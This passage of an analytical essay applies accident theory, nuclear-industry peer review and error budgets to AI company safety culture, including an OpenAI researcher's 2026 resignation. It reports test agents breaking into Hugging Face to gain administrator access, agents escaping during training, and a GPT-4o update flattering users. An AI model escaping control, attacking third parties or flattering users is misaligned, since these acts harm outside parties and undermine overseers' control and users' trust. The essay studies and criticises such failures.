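Perrow placed research firms among organisations that are complex but loosely coupled, because researchers can usually pause after a surprising result. OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 were complex, with some 1,200 agents trading messages. They were loosely coupled at first, since OpenAI had two weeks to think between the alert of June 27 and the attack on July 11. They became tightly coupled once the agents could run code at Hugging Face, where they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level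 access. Perrow's theory explains those 13 hours much better than it explains the two weeks. It also suggests that leaders can loosen the coupling on purpose, for example by holding back the next test until someone has explained the last alert.

### A test with nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the US military handled nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the optimists. The armed forces had discipline, money, backup systems and commanders who dreaded an accident, and they had never set off a nuclear weapon by mistake. Sagan searched the records for near misses.

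He found many. On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal to take off instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them. Three days later, radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because a satellite had come over the horizon while they were running a test tape of such an attack.

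Even backup safety measures created danger. In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an American base at Thule, Greenland. It had been circling to monitor an early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell whether the radar was broken or destroyed. If the bomber had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have seen the signs they expected from a Soviet attack.

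Sagan also found that officers had reasons to hide or play down such events, which kept others from learning from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. La Porte replied that he and his colleagues had described how some organisations achieve excellent records, and had never claimed those records would last for ever. The absence of an accidental war counts in their favour. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can say of any system with a clean record that its accident hasn't happened yet.

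The lesson from Sagan for AI companies is to be suspicious of a clean record and of every added safeguard. OpenAI's automatic stop was also a backup, and when it failed on September 20, staff were confused about whether the run should have ended.

### Who has agreed to take the loss?

A more recent criticism is that leaders treat culture as something they can install. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), named after a common score for a model's accuracy, reviews disasters from Chernobyl to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and applies their lessons to AI. It accepts that a good culture can allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether that decision stands depends on the organisation having already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Otherwise, staff have to persuade the organisation to accept the loss each time.

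Silicon Valley Bank's risk department warned, after an internal test, that rising interest rates would badly hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, suffered a run and collapsed. More psychological safety would have done little to help, since staff had already reported the problem.

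Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of official critics. In experiments, a group member assigned to play devil's advocate has little effect when the others know the dissent isn't sincere. Someone whose job is to object needs independence, information, protection and some power over the decision. Paperwork can also become a ritual that staff perform because an auditor expects it.

The US Navy's submarine programme shows what a commitment made in advance can achieve. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. The last of these, *Thresher*, sank with 129 people aboard, and the Navy then created SUBSAFE, a programme that controls all work affecting the hull's ability to keep out water. Independent engineers decide which designs and repairs are acceptable, and the manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among those. Since then the Navy has lost one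 submarine, *Scorpion*, in 1968. The Navy had cut safety work from *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return it to service sooner, but nobody has established why it sank.

Software companies make a commitment of this kind with an "error budget", which Google's engineers developed to settle arguments about when to launch. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it fails for longer, the team stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can overrule this rule, but Kroll and colleagues note that the engineers deliberately make overruling it awkward and expect a postmortem afterwards.

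An AI company could give each research group a budget of, say, two hours a quarter for severe alerts left unresolved past the time limit. A group that used up its budget could not start new runs until the next quarter. This would work less well than Google's budget for outages, because customers notice outages, but a breach can go unnoticed and never be counted.

*Unsafe at any AUC* relies on selected failures, so it can't show how often organisations with bad incentives avoid disaster. It also makes culture and incentives seem more separate than they are, since the chief executive who shapes a company's culture usually also sets the bonuses and launch dates. Leaders have less control over competition, which is why Kroll and colleagues think regulators have to step in where safety conflicts with a company's interests in both the short and the long run.

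### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. In October 2026 he published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his view that this period of trial and error has to end. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he argues in the essay that the method is bound to produce periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more powerful.

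If failures become more costly with each launch, the expected loss grows quickly even when the chance of failure stays the same. Suppose each of 12 launches has a 5% chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If every failure costs $10 million, the expected loss over all 12 launches is $6 million, which may be a fair price for what the company learns. But if the cost starts at $10 million and doubles with each launch, the expected loss is about $2 billion, half of it from the last launch. To keep the expected loss per launch at $500,000, the company would have to reduce the chance of failure to about 1 in 41,000 by the twelfth launch, and it could never confirm a figure that low by launching models and watching what happens.

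Robinson therefore wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants and busy airports. He calls for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). As far as he knew, none of his colleagues in three and a half years had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He also wants a new science that can establish whether models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones.

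Robinson blames culture, but much of what he describes sounds like incentives. He calls his former colleagues smart people who work hard and try to make good choices, and says the company sprints from one launch to the next. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024, writing that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). People who are content with their employer rarely resign and criticize it publicly, so we can't tell from these two accounts how most safety staff feel. But both men had senior safety jobs, and OpenAI's leaders had two years between their resignations to fix the problem.

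OpenAI told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin reports that the company also said it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Its recent conduct partly supports the claim about slowing down. It had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of its own test results, but its two training pauses came after agents had escaped, which is how Robinson says the company operates. The published parts of the reply don't address his point about experience, although hiring a few people who have run reactors or control towers would cost OpenAI very little.

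### What can be learned only by releasing a model?

There is a better case for iterative deployment than the one in OpenAI's short statement. Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from physics, but nobody can calculate what hundreds of millions of people will ask a chatbot, or how its answers will affect them over months. OpenAI's tests of a GPT-4o update missed its tendency to flatter users, which users noticed within days of its release. Frequent small releases also give everyone else time to adapt, and they keep each surprise much smaller than if a company developed models in secret for three years and then released the strongest.

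Industries that are now careful also learned by failing. Kroll and colleagues cite a saying from aviation that "checklists are written in blood". But waiting may also do harm. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that defenders need capable AI to protect hospitals and power grids from attackers who already have it, though he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

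These are good reasons to release a chatbot gradually, when the company can notice harm quickly and withdraw the model. They don't apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. OpenAI wasn't learning from the public's use, and the test harmed another company that hadn't agreed to take part. Trial and error is reasonable where a company can undo its errors and bears most of the harm itself. Before giving agents hacking tasks, a company should have to show that its barriers work, as a nuclear operator would.

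### What the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at each site, watching people work. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it has presented them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, which made a bad grade embarrassing. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

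The operators had a strong reason to care about one another's mistakes, as the title of Joseph Rees's book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), suggests. Another accident anywhere might have turned the public against all of them, and federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers.

Safety did improve. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO was not the only cause. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter, operators gained experience, and owners had a commercial reason to run reactors carefully, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

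Peer pressure alone sometimes failed. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner acted only after the regulator used its power to close the plant. In 1987 the Commission learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and ordered a shutdown. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year.

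AI companies lack most of these conditions:

| | US nuclear operators after 1979 | Leading AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Most sold electricity in separate territories | They compete for the same customers and researchers |
| Peer review | Teams visit every plant and grade it | The Frontier Model Forum shares information but doesn't grade its members |
| Insurance | Premiums depend partly on the grade | No shared insurer ties premiums to a safety grade |
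| Cost of a rival's accident | Every owner may have to pay | Others may suffer from public anger, but owe nothing |
| Government power | A federal regulator can shut a plant | No US federal regulator can stop a training run on safety grounds |
| Knowledge of normal behaviour | Operators know what a healthy reactor looks like | Researchers often can't explain why agents behave as they do |

Competition is the hardest of these to change. A reactor engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would help their own company take its customers, while an OpenAI researcher inspecting Anthropic would see secrets worth billions. Independent inspectors would avoid this problem. Brundage and colleagues propose accredited auditors who must disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, with a separate body to check their work.

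They also want governments to clarify whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require AI companies that sell to government to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. Insurance would help less than it did in the nuclear industry if the premiums were small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in nearly $1 billion a week. If a week's delay costs it a tenth of that, or almost $100 million, a $10 million discount for good safety practice won't persuade it to wait.

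Robinson's comparison therefore works better as a description of what AI companies need than as a plan they could adopt immediately. They could copy the redundancy and the inspections fairly quickly, but governments would have to establish the shared liability and the power to close a plant.

### Measuring culture from outside

Inspectors can count broken valves, but culture is harder to measure, and a company that knows the test can prepare for it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and see governance records, and to protect their criteria against gaming. Three methods could be combined:

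| Method | What it can reveal | How a company could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Whether people expect a warning to change anything | Managers hint that a poor result will hurt the share price | The auditor runs the survey and includes people who left in the past year |
| Interviews | What happened to the last person who objected | Executives choose the interviewees and coach them | The auditor picks names at random from old duty rosters |
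| Audit of past warnings | Whether warnings changed decisions | Staff raise serious doubts by phone and log only trivial ones | The auditor compares the log with messages, calendars and launch dates |

The audit of past warnings is probably the most useful, because it examines what leaders did when acting on a warning would have been expensive. The auditor would sample warnings from the previous year and find out who received each one, what they decided and why. At OpenAI, the sample might include the two employees' emails about monitoring and the executives' answer.

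The auditor should separate warnings that require only small fixes from those that would delay a launch, because a high overall response rate can hide inaction on the second kind. Suppose a company received 40 warnings and acted on 28 of them, or 70%. Thirty of the warnings required only small fixes, and the company acted on 27. The other ten would have delayed a launch, and it acted on one. Its staff may still answer the survey favorably, because most of them have only ever raised warnings that required small fixes.

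Acting on every warning would not be ideal either, since some are mistaken. A company that aimed to act on a high percentage of warnings could also do so by discouraging difficult ones. Ten cases are too few for reliable statistics, so the auditor would have to read all ten and judge whether each refusal gave a reason that an engineer without a stake in the launch would accept.
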